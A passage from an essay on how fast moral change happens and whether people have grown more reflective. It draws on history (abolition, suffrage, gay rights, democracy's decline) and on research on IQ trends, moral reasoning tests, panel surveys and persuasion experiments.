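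The 37% who voted for the proposal were a slightly larger share than the 33% who voted for women's suffrage in 1959. Suffrage passed 12 years later, in 1971, and if opposition to factory farming grew at the same pace, it would win a Swiss vote in 2034. However, Swiss women could campaign for themselves by marching, writing to newspapers and arguing with their husbands, which farmed animals can't do.

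Slow progress is much worse for animals than it looks on paper. If people do end factory farming, each extra decade they take will mean another 700 billion deaths at the present rate. With slavery, campaigners had at least stopped British ships from carrying more people across the Atlantic before abolition.

### Changes that went backwards

People have often lost rights after winning them. In New Jersey, women who owned enough property could vote from 1776 until the state took that right away in 1807. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Louisiana had about 130,000 black men registered to vote in 1896. The state then adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them, and by 1904 it had about 1,300.

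The gay rights movement suffered one of the worst reversals, and a forecast based on the pace of change in Berlin up to 1929 would have been far too optimistic. The movement began there in 1897, more than fifty years before the Mattachine Society was founded. In 1929, a committee of the German parliament voted to repeal the law against sex between men. The Nazis took power four years later, destroyed the movement and made the law harsher. West Germany kept the Nazi version of the law until 1969.

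Support for gay rights has also begun to fall in the United States. Gallup found that 65% of Americans favoured legal same-sex marriage in May 2026, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. The share who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% within a year and was 62% in 2026. Acceptance of changing one's gender has fallen from 46% in 2021, when Gallup first asked about it, to 38%.

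The 2026 poll covered 1,001 adults (Fox 13 News, *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows*, 2026), so a yearly change of a point or two could easily be chance. A six-point fall probably isn't, especially as support has slipped a little every year since 2023. Most of the change has been among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. That is 4.5 points a year, more than twice as fast as support among all Americans had risen. Some of it may reflect people joining or leaving the party, but movement between parties can't explain the whole decline, because Democrats' support hasn't changed and independents' has fallen too.

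Democracy has declined for longer. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated 2026) counts 95 democracies in 2016 and 87 in 2025. The number of liberal democracies, which also have effective courts and limits on the government, fell from 45 in 2009 to 31. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74% of the world's people now live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005.

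The number of people living in democracies fell by 1.7 billion between 2016 and 2025, largely because these data reclassified India, which has 1.4 billion people, as an autocracy. At least one other index still counts India as a democracy. The main measures all show that the world has become less democratic, but they differ on how much.

The reversal has also been about as quick as the advance. Nord and colleagues calculate that the level of democracy the average person lives under rose until 2003 and has since fallen back to its 1978 level, so 25 years of gains were lost in 22. The average across countries, which gives Luxembourg as much weight as India, has fallen back only to its 1995 level. Democracy has recovered from a worse reversal. More than half of the world's democracies broke down in the 1930s, and there were later far more of them than ever before. But a right that takes two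 generations to win and one to lose needs continued defense.

### Fifty years at ten times the speed

If a century's worth of technological progress happened in a decade, a moral campaign that still took fifty years would span 500 years of progress at the old pace, roughly the time from Martin Luther to the present. The American campaign for women's votes, which took 72 years, would span 720. Reformers who set out to protect one kind of digital mind might win their law long after companies had stopped making that kind.

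This calculation assumes that technology keeps up its new pace for all fifty years, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only for a decade of it. If progress then returned to its old rate, the campaign would span ten fast years and forty ordinary ones, or 140 years' worth of technology. That is a much smaller number, but it isn't very comforting, because the campaign would be only a fifth of the way through when the fast decade ended. The campaign against slavery reached that point in 1796, eleven years before the slave trade ended.

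To keep the old ratio between moral and technological change, campaigns would also have to become ten times as fast. At that speed, support for same-sex marriage would have risen from 27% to 71% in about two and a half years, or 17 points a year. The largest yearly change in the Gallup figures is a seven-point drop in moral acceptance between 2022 and 2023.

Faster communication might close some of the gap, since Clarkson travelled around Britain on horseback and his successors could reach a billion people in an afternoon. But the American campaign for gay rights had television and later the internet, and it still took longer to win marriage than the British campaign took to abolish slavery. The two causes are so different that the comparison proves little, but it fits the history of abolition, where news of the cause spread within a few years and the rest of the time went on politics. Faster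 communication doesn't bring elections forward, and it also helps opponents, as the recent falls in support suggest.

Moral change can also look faster than it is because historians write about campaigns that won and seldom about causes that made no progress for 300 years. But people may remember abolition and women's suffrage partly because they were such long struggles, while easier changes, such as the end of foot-binding in China, attract less attention. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, the sociologist Sidney Gamble found that 99% of women born before 1890 had had their feet bound, and none born after 1919. A custom that had lasted for centuries disappeared there in about thirty years. Parents could stop without waiting for a vote in Parliament, but this was still far slower than the five years a campaign would need to match technology at ten times its old speed.

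The starting dates are the least certain part of the comparison. Abolition took 46 years from the founding of the London society, 96 from Lay's book and nearly three centuries from Las Casas. The campaign against factory farming is 59 years old, but the argument against eating animals is more than 1,700 years old. An early start could help with questions about AI, since people can argue about a technology before it exists. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote about the civil rights of robots in 1964. If the count starts there, the debate has already lasted longer than the 46 years from the London society's founding to abolition, though it has not yet produced anything like the petitions of the 1790s.

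## Whether people have become more reflective

To find out whether people have become more reflective, one would want to know how each generation arrived at its values. Polls and the dates of reforms don't show this, and nobody polled people about it in 1850. Researchers have instead measured things that may go along with reflection: how well people reason about abstractions, which reasons they accept for a moral judgement, and which words they publish.

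### A century of rising test scores

Intelligence test records go back about a hundred years. Test makers set the average score at 100 for the people of the day, and later generations usually score higher on the same test. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a moral philosopher who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* reports that two large meta-analyses put the rise at about three points a decade over the last century. In *Why our IQ levels are higher than our grandparents'*, Flynn (2013) calculated that people of a century ago would average 70 by modern standards, and people today would average 130 by theirs.

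A score of 70 is near the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and Flynn didn't think that half the population had been disabled in 1913. He imagined an archaeologist who finds old records from a shooting range. They show people hitting the bullseye once a minute in 1865 and a hundred times a minute by 1918, because they had exchanged muskets for machine guns, not because their eyesight had improved. Flynn thought people had similarly acquired new mental equipment by learning to sort things into abstract categories, apply logic to those categories, and take hypothetical questions seriously.

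He cited interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria held with villagers in the early Soviet Union to show how people reasoned without this equipment. Luria told one man that there are no camels in Germany and that Hamburg is a German city, then asked him whether there were camels in Hamburg. The man thought there ought to be, if it was large enough. Luria told another man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow at the North Pole. The man wouldn't say what colour the bears there were. He had only seen brown ones, and he wanted to hear it from a reliable witness.

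People have improved most at the kind of problem Luria set. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports gains in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) about twice as large as those in crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge). Flynn credited longer schooling and more demanding jobs. Ohio tested its 14-year-olds on facts such as the state capitals in 1910, whereas in 1990 it asked them why a state's largest city is rarely its capital.

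### Where the scores fell

Intelligence test scores have stopped rising in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites one review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and another that found them in thirteen countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* compiles results from decades of testing conscripts. Norwegian scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to fall sharply. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. Danish scores had stalled by the 1990s.

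Researchers disagree about how much of this is a decline in ability. One group attributes the Norwegian fall partly to people doing arithmetic on digital devices and partly to outdated words in the vocabulary tests. A more recent Norwegian study attributes much of the change to the tests themselves. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* suggests that nutrition and medical care may also have already produced most of the gains in test scores that they can.

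Scores kept rising for longer in other countries. Flynn said in 2012 that they were still rising by about three points a decade in the United States, Britain and Germany, although later researchers have reported a slowdown and even a reversal in the United States. Austrian scores rose between 2005 and 2018, but people's scores on different parts of the test became less closely correlated over the same years. *To g or Not to g?* (2026), a study of children aged 7 to 15, likewise found that the gains on each part of a test didn't simply depend on how closely that part reflects general ability. People seem to have improved at particular skills, so practice with shapes and analogies may not have made them better at thinking about their obligations to strangers.

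### Waking up black

Flynn thought people had become more reflective. When he came home from university in 1955, he asked his father, an Irishman with a mild prejudice against black people, how he would feel if he woke up black the next morning. His father thought this was a stupid question, because nobody had ever woken up black. Someone who takes the question seriously has to defend a principle. If he believes that people shouldn't suffer unless they are guilty of something, he can exclude black people only by claiming that they are all somehow tainted, and his children can then give counterexamples.

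Flynn thought politicians had changed too. In Scientific American's *The Flynn Effect* (2012), he recalled that congressmen debating women's suffrage in 1918 said on the record that their wives didn't want to vote and that this settled the matter. He thought a politician would be humiliated to say this today, because people now expect at least a façade of logic. One of his interviewers replied that the old mindset had returned to Congress.

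These are anecdotes, and the history of abolition doesn't fit them well. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the slave trade more than a century before the rise in test scores that Flynn described. Few people had much schooling at the time of the petitions, but the signers could evidently imagine conditions on a slave ship without training in abstract puzzles. Flynn's claim is more plausible if it concerns only the quality of argument. People have long been able to pity strangers, but they may have become better at noticing when their principles conflict.

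Noticing a conflict doesn't settle which side of it to give up. Flynn expected a modern racist, when asked about waking up black, to say that it would change him as a person. This is a cleverer answer than the one Flynn's father gave, but it leaves the prejudice unchanged. Flynn also described the bankers who caused the financial crisis as cognitively agile and perhaps morally remiss. People can use the same skill to test their values or to defend whatever they already wanted to do. Luria's villager, meanwhile, showed some reflection when he refused to take a stranger's word about bears.

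### Choosing the best reason

The Defining Issues Test comes closer to measuring reflection about values because it looks at the reasons people accept for moral judgements. The psychologist James Rest developed it in the 1970s from the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral reasoning develops in stages. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* explains how Kohlberg grouped these stages into three levels. At the pre-conventional level, people decide by what will bring them punishment or reward. At the conventional level, they try to keep good relationships or follow their society's norms. At the postconventional level, they judge the laws and norms themselves by moral principles.

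People taking the test read several dilemmas. In one, a father is thinking of stealing food for his starving family from the warehouse of a rich man who is hoarding it. For each one, they rate and rank twelve considerations. Most are fragments of arguments from one of the three levels, but a few sound lofty and mean nothing, to catch anyone who is trying to impress. The original score is the proportion of postconventional considerations among those a person ranks as most important, whatever they think the father should do.

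Scores rise with level of education, which accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in large mixed samples, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*. In a dozen studies covering 755 American students, scores rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large gain, between the first and last years of college. Courses in which students discuss moral dilemmas also raise scores, by about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in the comparison groups.

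Critics usually object that the scale rewards liberal answers. A devout woman might think for years about whether a doctor may hasten a dying patient's death, and conclude that only God can decide when a life should end. The test's designers class an appeal to the will of God as conventional, so her years of thought would not raise her score. Political scientists and philosophers had the highest scores in early studies, and Rest used them to mark the top of the scale. They also tended to agree about what the people in the stories should do. The designers now count how often other people's choices match that group's, and call the result a measure of humanitarian liberalism.

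Scores on the test typically have a correlation of 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development replies that the scores still predict behaviour and professional decisions after accounting for political attitudes and verbal ability. That is good evidence that the test measures something besides politics, but even a partial overlap with politics is a problem for tracking change over time. If a society moved to the left because of fashion, its average score could rise without anyone having thought harder.

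There is little evidence on how scores have changed between generations. In *Moral reasoning development*, Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues give norms based on 73,740 people who took the revised test between 2011 and 2020, but norms can reveal a trend only when compared with earlier scores from similar people. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* compared three cohorts of second-year medical students and found no difference between them, but three cohorts on one course are a small sample. In a draft conference paper, *Measuring Moral Judgments from a Neo-Kohlbergian Perspective*, Thoma (2014) remarks that considerations of self-interest and personal relationships increasingly appeal to people who take the test, but he gives no figures.

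The spread of higher education is indirect evidence that the average has risen. Flynn said that 12% of Americans had some higher education in 1950, compared with more than 50% about sixty years later. If each of the additional 40% had gained 0.8 standard deviations, the population average would have risen by about a third of a standard deviation (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32). The real figure is probably smaller, since many students leave early and some would have developed without college. The estimate also assumes that the test measures reflection and not just the opinions people pick up at university.

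### Words of reason and words of feeling

In *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021) counted how often the 5,000 most common words in English and in Spanish appeared each year from 1850 to 2019 in the millions of books that Google has scanned. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how the frequencies of these words changed together. One pattern separated old-fashioned words such as "carriage" from modern ones such as "tech". In the other, words such as "imagine", "angry" and "mother" slowly became less common from the nineteenth century and then surged in recent decades, while words such as "report", "council" and "committee" did the opposite.

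Scheffer and colleagues suspected that the second pattern reflected a shift between reasoning and intuition. To test this, they compiled one list of words about science and quantity, such as "data", "analysis" and "percent", and another about belief and the senses, such as "faith", "soul" and "feel". The rational words became more common until about 1980 and then less common, with a faster decline after about 2007. In a commentary in the same journal, *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition*, DeDeo notes that rational words outnumbered intuitive ones by about three to one at the peak in 1980. By 2020 the ratio was roughly one to one, as it had been in about 1880.

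Part of the fall comes from changes in the collection. Fiction made up about 5% of the English books until 1975 and about 35% in recent years, and novels contain more words about feelings. Scheffer and colleagues found the same reversal after removing most of the fiction, though the rise in intuitive words was smaller. They also found it in the *New York Times*, where DeDeo puts the shift at about 50%, compared with a threefold change in books.

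DeDeo repeated the analysis on three other newspapers. All three showed the long rise, but the evidence for a fall was weaker. In *The Guardian*, rational words peaked in the 1950s, about thirty years too early to match the reversal. In the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and the *Santa Fe New Mexican*, they peaked around the 1980s and then declined only a little. None of the newspapers showed the faster decline after 2000 that one would expect if social media were the cause. Scheffer and colleagues themselves point out that the reversal began decades before social media existed.

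He also observes that the collection doesn't reflect how many people read each book. In 1993, sentences beginning with the name of the philosopher Jacques Derrida were about half as common in it as sentences beginning with the word "Depression", although self-help books on depression must have had vastly more readers. The growth of an academic field can therefore change the relative frequency of words even if hardly anyone reads its books.

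Another critic, Kun Sun, argued that writing had simply become more like speech. In *Reply to Sun* (2022), Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues answered that the formal words he counted had begun to decline by the end of the Second World War, about 35 years before their trend reversed. But they agreed that the informal words he counted had closely followed their trend, so a more conversational style could still explain much of the reversal.

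The earlier rise has more support. *The Expression of Emotions in 20th Century Books* (Acerbi, Lampos and colleagues, 2013) found that words for emotions became less common over the twentieth century, although it also relied on Google's collection. Scheffer and colleagues cite other research that found words about causes, such as "because" and "hence", became more common over two centuries in books, scientific articles and the *New York Times*. These words are a better sign of reasoning than "percent" because people use them to connect claims.

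The word lists are poorly suited to measuring reflection about values. "Think", "doubt", "truth" and "wisdom" all count as intuitive, while "chemicals", "area" and "pressure" count as rational. If Marta had written in her diary that she doubted whether she believed her principle about human suffering, the entry would have added to the intuitive count, and the manual for her boiler would have scored as much more rational. Technical language can also disguise an absence of thought. DeDeo recalls that the officials who planned the Vietnam War used scientific language to justify what they had already decided to do. He suggests that word counts may reflect the prestige of different ways of writing, and a rise in the prestige of technical prose is probably the safest interpretation of the trend up to 1980.

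### When each rise ended

More recently, reading has declined. Time's *Decline of student test scores* (2026) reports Stanford project data showing that American schoolchildren in 2025 were behind those in 2015 by about 60% of a school year in reading and 40% in mathematics. The decline began before 2015. A child who reads less well isn't necessarily less thoughtful, but people who struggle with long texts will find it harder to follow a long argument. Flynn had already noticed that young Americans were reading less history and literature. He thought people could have humane principles, reason well about them, and still be unable to judge a war if they didn't know how earlier ones had gone.

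The whole record could show that people have steadily become more reflective, that they did so until some point and then stopped, or that there is no single trend. The dates when the various measures peaked help distinguish between these possibilities.

| Measure | When the rise ended |
|---|---|
| Rational words in *The Guardian* | 1950s |
| Rational words in books and the *New York Times* | About 1980 |
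| Test scores of Danish conscripts | By the 1990s |
| Test scores of Norwegian conscripts | Mid-1990s |
| Test scores of Finnish conscripts | 1997 |
| Reading scores of American schoolchildren | Before 2015 |
| Test scores in Austria | Still rising in 2018 |

People have not become steadily more reflective. Several of the measures, taken separately, fit a rise that later ended, but those rises ended more than half a century apart. If some general cause had made people less reflective, the measures should have turned at roughly the same time. Two of them even moved in opposite directions within the United States, where people kept gaining about three points a decade on intelligence tests for some thirty years after American books had begun to shift towards words of feeling.

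The evidence therefore fits the last reading best. By far the best-established finding is that people became much better at abstract reasoning during the twentieth century. Whether they also became more inclined to test their values is unknown, because the Defining Issues Test is the only one of these measures that comes close to measuring this, and it shows no clear trend.

### Being able to reflect and doing it

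A clear rise in ability still wouldn't show that people had applied it to their values. When Kohlberg interviewed people and asked them to explain their judgements about dilemmas, they seldom gave postconventional reasons. People choose such reasons much more often on the Defining Issues Test, where they only have to recognise them in a list. Thoma infers that people can see the merit of a principled reason without being able to put it into words. Outside the test, they have no such list, and they may need someone like Marta's friend to raise the question.

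People who can reason about principles may also stop doing so. The study of medical students found that their postconventional scores rose modestly in the third and fourth years, then fell steadily until the sixth, as they moved from lectures to clinical work. Over the same period, they gave more weight to personal interest. They are very unlikely to have forgotten how to reason about principles in two years, but on the wards they would have had rules to follow, senior doctors to please and very little time.

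## What changes people's values

A society's average view can change because people change their minds or because other people take their place. These causes are hard to tell apart in polls that use a new sample each year, so researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly.

### Asking the same people three times

Suppose a man says in 2006 that abortion should be illegal for a woman who became pregnant through rape, and in 2008 says it should be legal. He may have changed his mind, or he may have misheard the question or been briefly swayed by something on the news. A third interview can help tell which. If he changed his mind, he will probably repeat his second answer. If one answer was a slip, it could have been either, so he is as likely to return to his first answer as to repeat his second.

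Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this idea to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. The important number is φ, the weight on the more recent answer. If people have settled views and stray from them at random, the two earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people change their minds and don't change back, φ rises towards 1. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for about 40% of questions the answers showed no sign of lasting change.

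The question about abortion after rape scored 0.62, higher than three-quarters of the others. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had only wavered, about half (129) would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change. This is probably too low. If 37 people (1.6%) had changed for good and the other 220 had wavered, all of the 37 and half of the 220 would have repeated the new answer, which also gives 147.

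Kiley and Vaisey estimated that fewer than 1% of people changed lastingly on most questions, and that no question reached 5%. Lasting change was most common in confidence in the executive branch, confidence in banks, and people's belief that they could find a good job. Americans got a new president and went through a financial crisis in those years, so they may have been responding to these events without changing their values.

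In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley tested the same questions with a different statistical method, analyzing each group of respondents separately. Settled views explained the answers better in 71% of 536 tests, and lasting change explained them better in 16%. Only three questions showed lasting change in every group: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars, and had a gun at home. None of these is a moral view, and people can keep a gun at home without thinking about it.

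Both analyses cover only four years for each person. The first also can't detect a shift that moves everybody equally, because the constant α absorbs it. More change appears over longer periods. Philipp Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. But the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, enough to move somebody from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

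Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that these findings hardly conflict, since with enough data you can detect some change on almost anything. They used 609 questions from five countries to measure how much change mattered. After they set aside random fluctuation, change during the survey typically accounted for 9% of the differences among adults, and never for more than 26%. Views on gender roles and civil liberties were among the most stable. The other 91% doesn't all date from childhood, though, because if a woman joined the survey at fifty, it includes any earlier changes in her views.

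On more than 80% of the American questions, lasting change mattered less among people with a college degree than among those without one. One might expect the opposite, since graduates have had more training in reflection. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college settles people's views instead of leaving them open to new information. Graduates may have done their reflecting early, or become better at defending what they already think.

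### Growing older

People's values could change while their opinions on policy, such as abortion law, stay the same. In two groups of surveys, researchers have asked people directly what matters to them in life.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, uses surveys of 7,833 Germans from 1990 to 2016, though most took part for only some of those years. The typical participant was about 21 at the start and 45 at the end. On a four-point scale, people without higher education came to care less about success and money (from 3.21 to 2.86) and about travel and fulfilling their potential (from 3.00 to 2.57). They came to care slightly more about helping others and being politically active (from 2.60 to 2.75). Most of the change happened between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties.

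They also came to care more about what psychologists call conservation values, which include security and tradition. But the survey measured these by asking about a happy partnership and having children. A man who thinks children matter more at forty than he did at twenty may think so just because he has become a father. His values have changed, and he may well endorse the change, but it didn't require an argument.

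Dutch evidence shows that much of what looks like change in people's values is fluctuation. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. About half of the variation in participants' answers was between different answers by the same person, but each person's steady trend explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation.

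One value, universalism, did rise at every age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu measured it by how much people cared about equality, freedom and a world at peace. Its importance relative to people's other values grew by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. Kiley and Vaisey's method would miss this kind of shared shift. The rise may come from ageing or from living in the Netherlands in those years, and eleven years of data can't fully separate the two. Still, it suggests that adults can move together towards more inclusive values, though slowly.

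### The speed limit

If adults mostly keep their views, change in a society's values depends largely on cohort replacement. Suppose adult life lasts sixty years and the population is stable, so each year about one adult in sixty dies and an eighteen-year-old takes their place. If 80% of eighteen-year-olds support a reform but only 20% of those who die did, overall support rises by one percentage point a year (the 60-point gap divided by sixty years). Even with such a wide gap, support would take about twenty years to grow from 30% to a majority. With a 20-point gap, it would take sixty.

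Generational replacement can raise support for a reform by at most about 1.7 points a year, and only if every new adult supports it and everyone who dies opposed it. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose at that rate for 26 years. Since plenty of young people opposed it and some old people didn't, many Americans must have changed their minds. Swiss men's support for women's suffrage also rose too fast for replacement to explain, unless very different men turned out to vote. The same limit applies to falls in support, and the recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage has exceeded it.

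Kiley and Vaisey found some of this in their panel data. Answers to all six of their questions about gay rights showed lasting change within individuals. Support for legalising marijuana rose in the same period, but they attribute that mainly to younger cohorts replacing older ones. They think the two issues differed because gay rights were constantly in the news and leaders changed sides, including President Obama and some prominent Republicans.

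This explanation is discouraging for anyone hoping to speed up moral change on many questions at once. Only a few issues can dominate public attention at any time. If new technology raised twenty moral questions within five years, most might get no more attention than marijuana did.

A change of mind doesn't have to involve reflection either. A voter who adopts her party leader's new position has changed her mind for the same sort of reason as Marta did in the canteen. Cohort replacement, meanwhile, can spread values that people reached through reflection. It explains when a society's average view moves, but not why the young disagree with the old. Their disagreement may come from reflection, since a seventeen-year-old who argues with her parents every evening may be examining her values more closely than she will at any later age.

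### Growing up safe

The best-known explanation of why generations differ in their values comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Their *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) argues that people give priority to whatever is scarce. People who grow up hungry or in danger value order, conformity and a strong group, while people who take survival for granted put more weight on choosing how to live and become more willing to let others choose too. People form these priorities mostly before adulthood and tend to keep them, so a country's values change a generation or so after its living conditions do.

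Inglehart and Welzel argue that industrialisation first weakens religious authority, because people come to rely on machines and bureaucracies. In their account, the move from factories to offices then weakens authority in general, because more people have to use their own judgement at work and education gives them more practice at it. Support for gender equality, tolerance of homosexuality and demands for a say in government grow together, and they call this cluster self-expression values.

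Their main evidence is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. Inglehart and Wayne Baker used its first three rounds, which covered 65 societies and three-quarters of the world's population, and found that richer societies were more secular and placed more value on self-expression. Differences between age groups are stronger evidence. In rich countries, the young hold these values much more strongly than the old, while in poor countries that have had little growth, the gap is much smaller. If people lost these values as they aged, the gap should be similar everywhere.

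Earlier surveys in Western Europe asked people to choose the two most important goals from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. In about 1970, people who chose order and prices outnumbered those who chose a greater say and free speech by about four to one. By 2000, the two groups were roughly equal. In each generation, support for a greater say and free speech fell when inflation was high and then recovered, and on average people didn't grow more concerned with order and prices as they aged.

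Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out that the list mentions prices but not jobs. When inflation fell and unemployment rose in the 1980s, people who were worried about the economy had less reason to choose prices, so they could appear to care less about material concerns. Other researchers doubt that the questions mean the same thing in different countries. A link between wealth and values also doesn't show which came first. Damian Ruck and colleagues, in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* (2018), used the ages of World Values Survey respondents to reconstruct earlier generations' values, and found that secularisation came before economic growth.

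Smallenbroek and colleagues reject the assumption that people's values stop developing in adulthood. But the changes they found were mostly slow and concentrated before forty, so their finding weakens Inglehart and Welzel's theory less than it seems to. The theory requires only that people keep most of the difference in values between growing up in a famine and growing up in a suburb. A harder problem for the theory is that societies with similar incomes still differ a good deal along old religious lines, as Inglehart himself found with Baker.

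Inglehart later allowed for faster change. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (2017), which he wrote with Eduard Ponarin and Ronald C. Inglehart, argues that values can shift slowly with the generations until a new view becomes the respectable one. Pressure to conform, which had been holding the change back, then speeds it up. This fits the history of opinion on same-sex marriage well. It also means the fastest stage of a moral change may be the least reflective.

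If the theory is right, a large part of the liberal trend came from the conditions people lived in rather than from reasons they considered. This fits Buchanan and Powell's view that safety makes inclusive morality possible. Safety explains why people became more open to choice and equality in general, but not why opinion moved so much faster on some questions than on others.

### Which side has the better arguments

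Pontus Strimling and colleagues tried to explain those differences in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019). They started from a finding in moral psychology that liberals and conservatives respond to partly different arguments. Almost everyone thinks an act is worse if it is harmful or unfair. Conservatives also give considerable weight to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, which persuade liberals much less.

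Suppose people occasionally reconsider a position after hearing an argument. An argument from harm can persuade anyone, while an argument from purity persuades mainly conservatives. Positions with better harm and fairness arguments should then gain support over time among both liberals and conservatives, with liberals ahead. The larger the advantage in these arguments, the faster support should grow. For example, it is easy to say how a ban on gay marriage is unfair to gay couples, and much harder to say whom a gay couple's marriage harms.

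To test this, Strimling and colleagues asked people which kinds of argument supported each side of various moral issues, and compared the answers with 44 years of American polls. All the predictions were highly accurate. Conservatives moved in the same direction as liberals, so today's conservatives can hold views that liberals held a few decades ago.

This is the best evidence that arguments give moral change a direction, but it is open to doubt because the researchers collected the ratings after most of the change had happened. By then, the winning side had spent decades putting its case in terms of harm and fairness, and people may have been repeating what they had heard. Earlier ratings might have been different, since plenty of Americans in 1972 would have said that homosexuality harmed children. A stricter test would be to have people rate the arguments on questions that are undecided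 today, then check in twenty years whether the ratings predicted how opinion changed.

The theory also explains which arguments persuade people, but it doesn't show that they should. If people find arguments about harm and fairness persuasive because of how they grew up, opinion will drift towards whatever those arguments support. A devout conservative could accept all of Strimling's results and conclude that her society had forgotten about purity.

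### A class about meat

An experiment can show more directly whether an argument changes what people do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the philosopher behind the expanding circle, ran one with 1,332 university students (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). Some students read an article defending vegetarianism, had the option of watching a related video, and discussed the subject for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. The others did the same with charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

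The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterward. Among the rest, it stayed at 52%. The fall is small, but it came from one article and one discussion, and measuring it didn't depend on what students said about their diets.

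It wasn't clear what had persuaded them. In a follow-up, the same researchers showed half the students a film with footage of factory farms, and opinion moved about as much among those who didn't see it. This suggests that reading and discussion were enough to change opinions, though the teaching assistants' manner or the other students' reactions may have mattered as much as the argument. The receipts cover a short period, so we can't tell from them whether students were eating less meat three years later.

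Even if one class can do this, people who teach ethics for a living do not seem to behave unusually well. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. Among ethicists, 60% considered it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Ethicists also did not do clearly better on most of the other behaviors studied, such as voting, giving to charity, and answering students' emails.

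The two results are compatible. The experiment compares students before and after a class, while the survey compares people who chose different careers, so ethicists might have behaved worse if they had studied chemistry. The effect of an argument may also fade. A student who has just met the case against factory farming may skip a few burgers, but a professor who has known it for twenty years may be used to eating meat even though she thinks it is wrong. In both studies, reflection changed beliefs more than behaviour. In the experiment, opinion differed by fourteen points and purchases fell by seven.

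### Change or noise

Research like this depends on people's answers reflecting their values, but moral judgements can be unstable even over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many years the transplant would give them, how many children depended on them, how much they drank, and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants judged sixty pairs in each of up to five sessions, over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

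The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same pair of patients about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and least consistent when four considerations favoured each. People who considered more factors changed their answers more often, as did those who took longer to decide, though that second link was weaker. So inconsistency isn't simply carelessness, since someone who weighs many factors and finds a case finely balanced may think carefully each time and still answer differently.

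To separate a change of values from inconsistency, Keswani and colleagues measured two things. One was how often a person answered the same question differently. The other was whether the person's apparent method of deciding had changed. For this, they fitted a statistical model to each session's sixty choices, and checked how often the models from different sessions agreed about new pairs of patients. Then they split the participants at the middle on each measure:

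| | Stable method | Changing method |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Unstable answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, even when their method was changing. People with unstable answers but a stable method kept weighing many factors similarly, which looks like indecision about close cases. People whose answers and method were both unstable changed how much weight they gave each factor between sessions. Because the researchers split participants at the median, about half had to count as unstable on each measure, so the table doesn't show how common real instability is.

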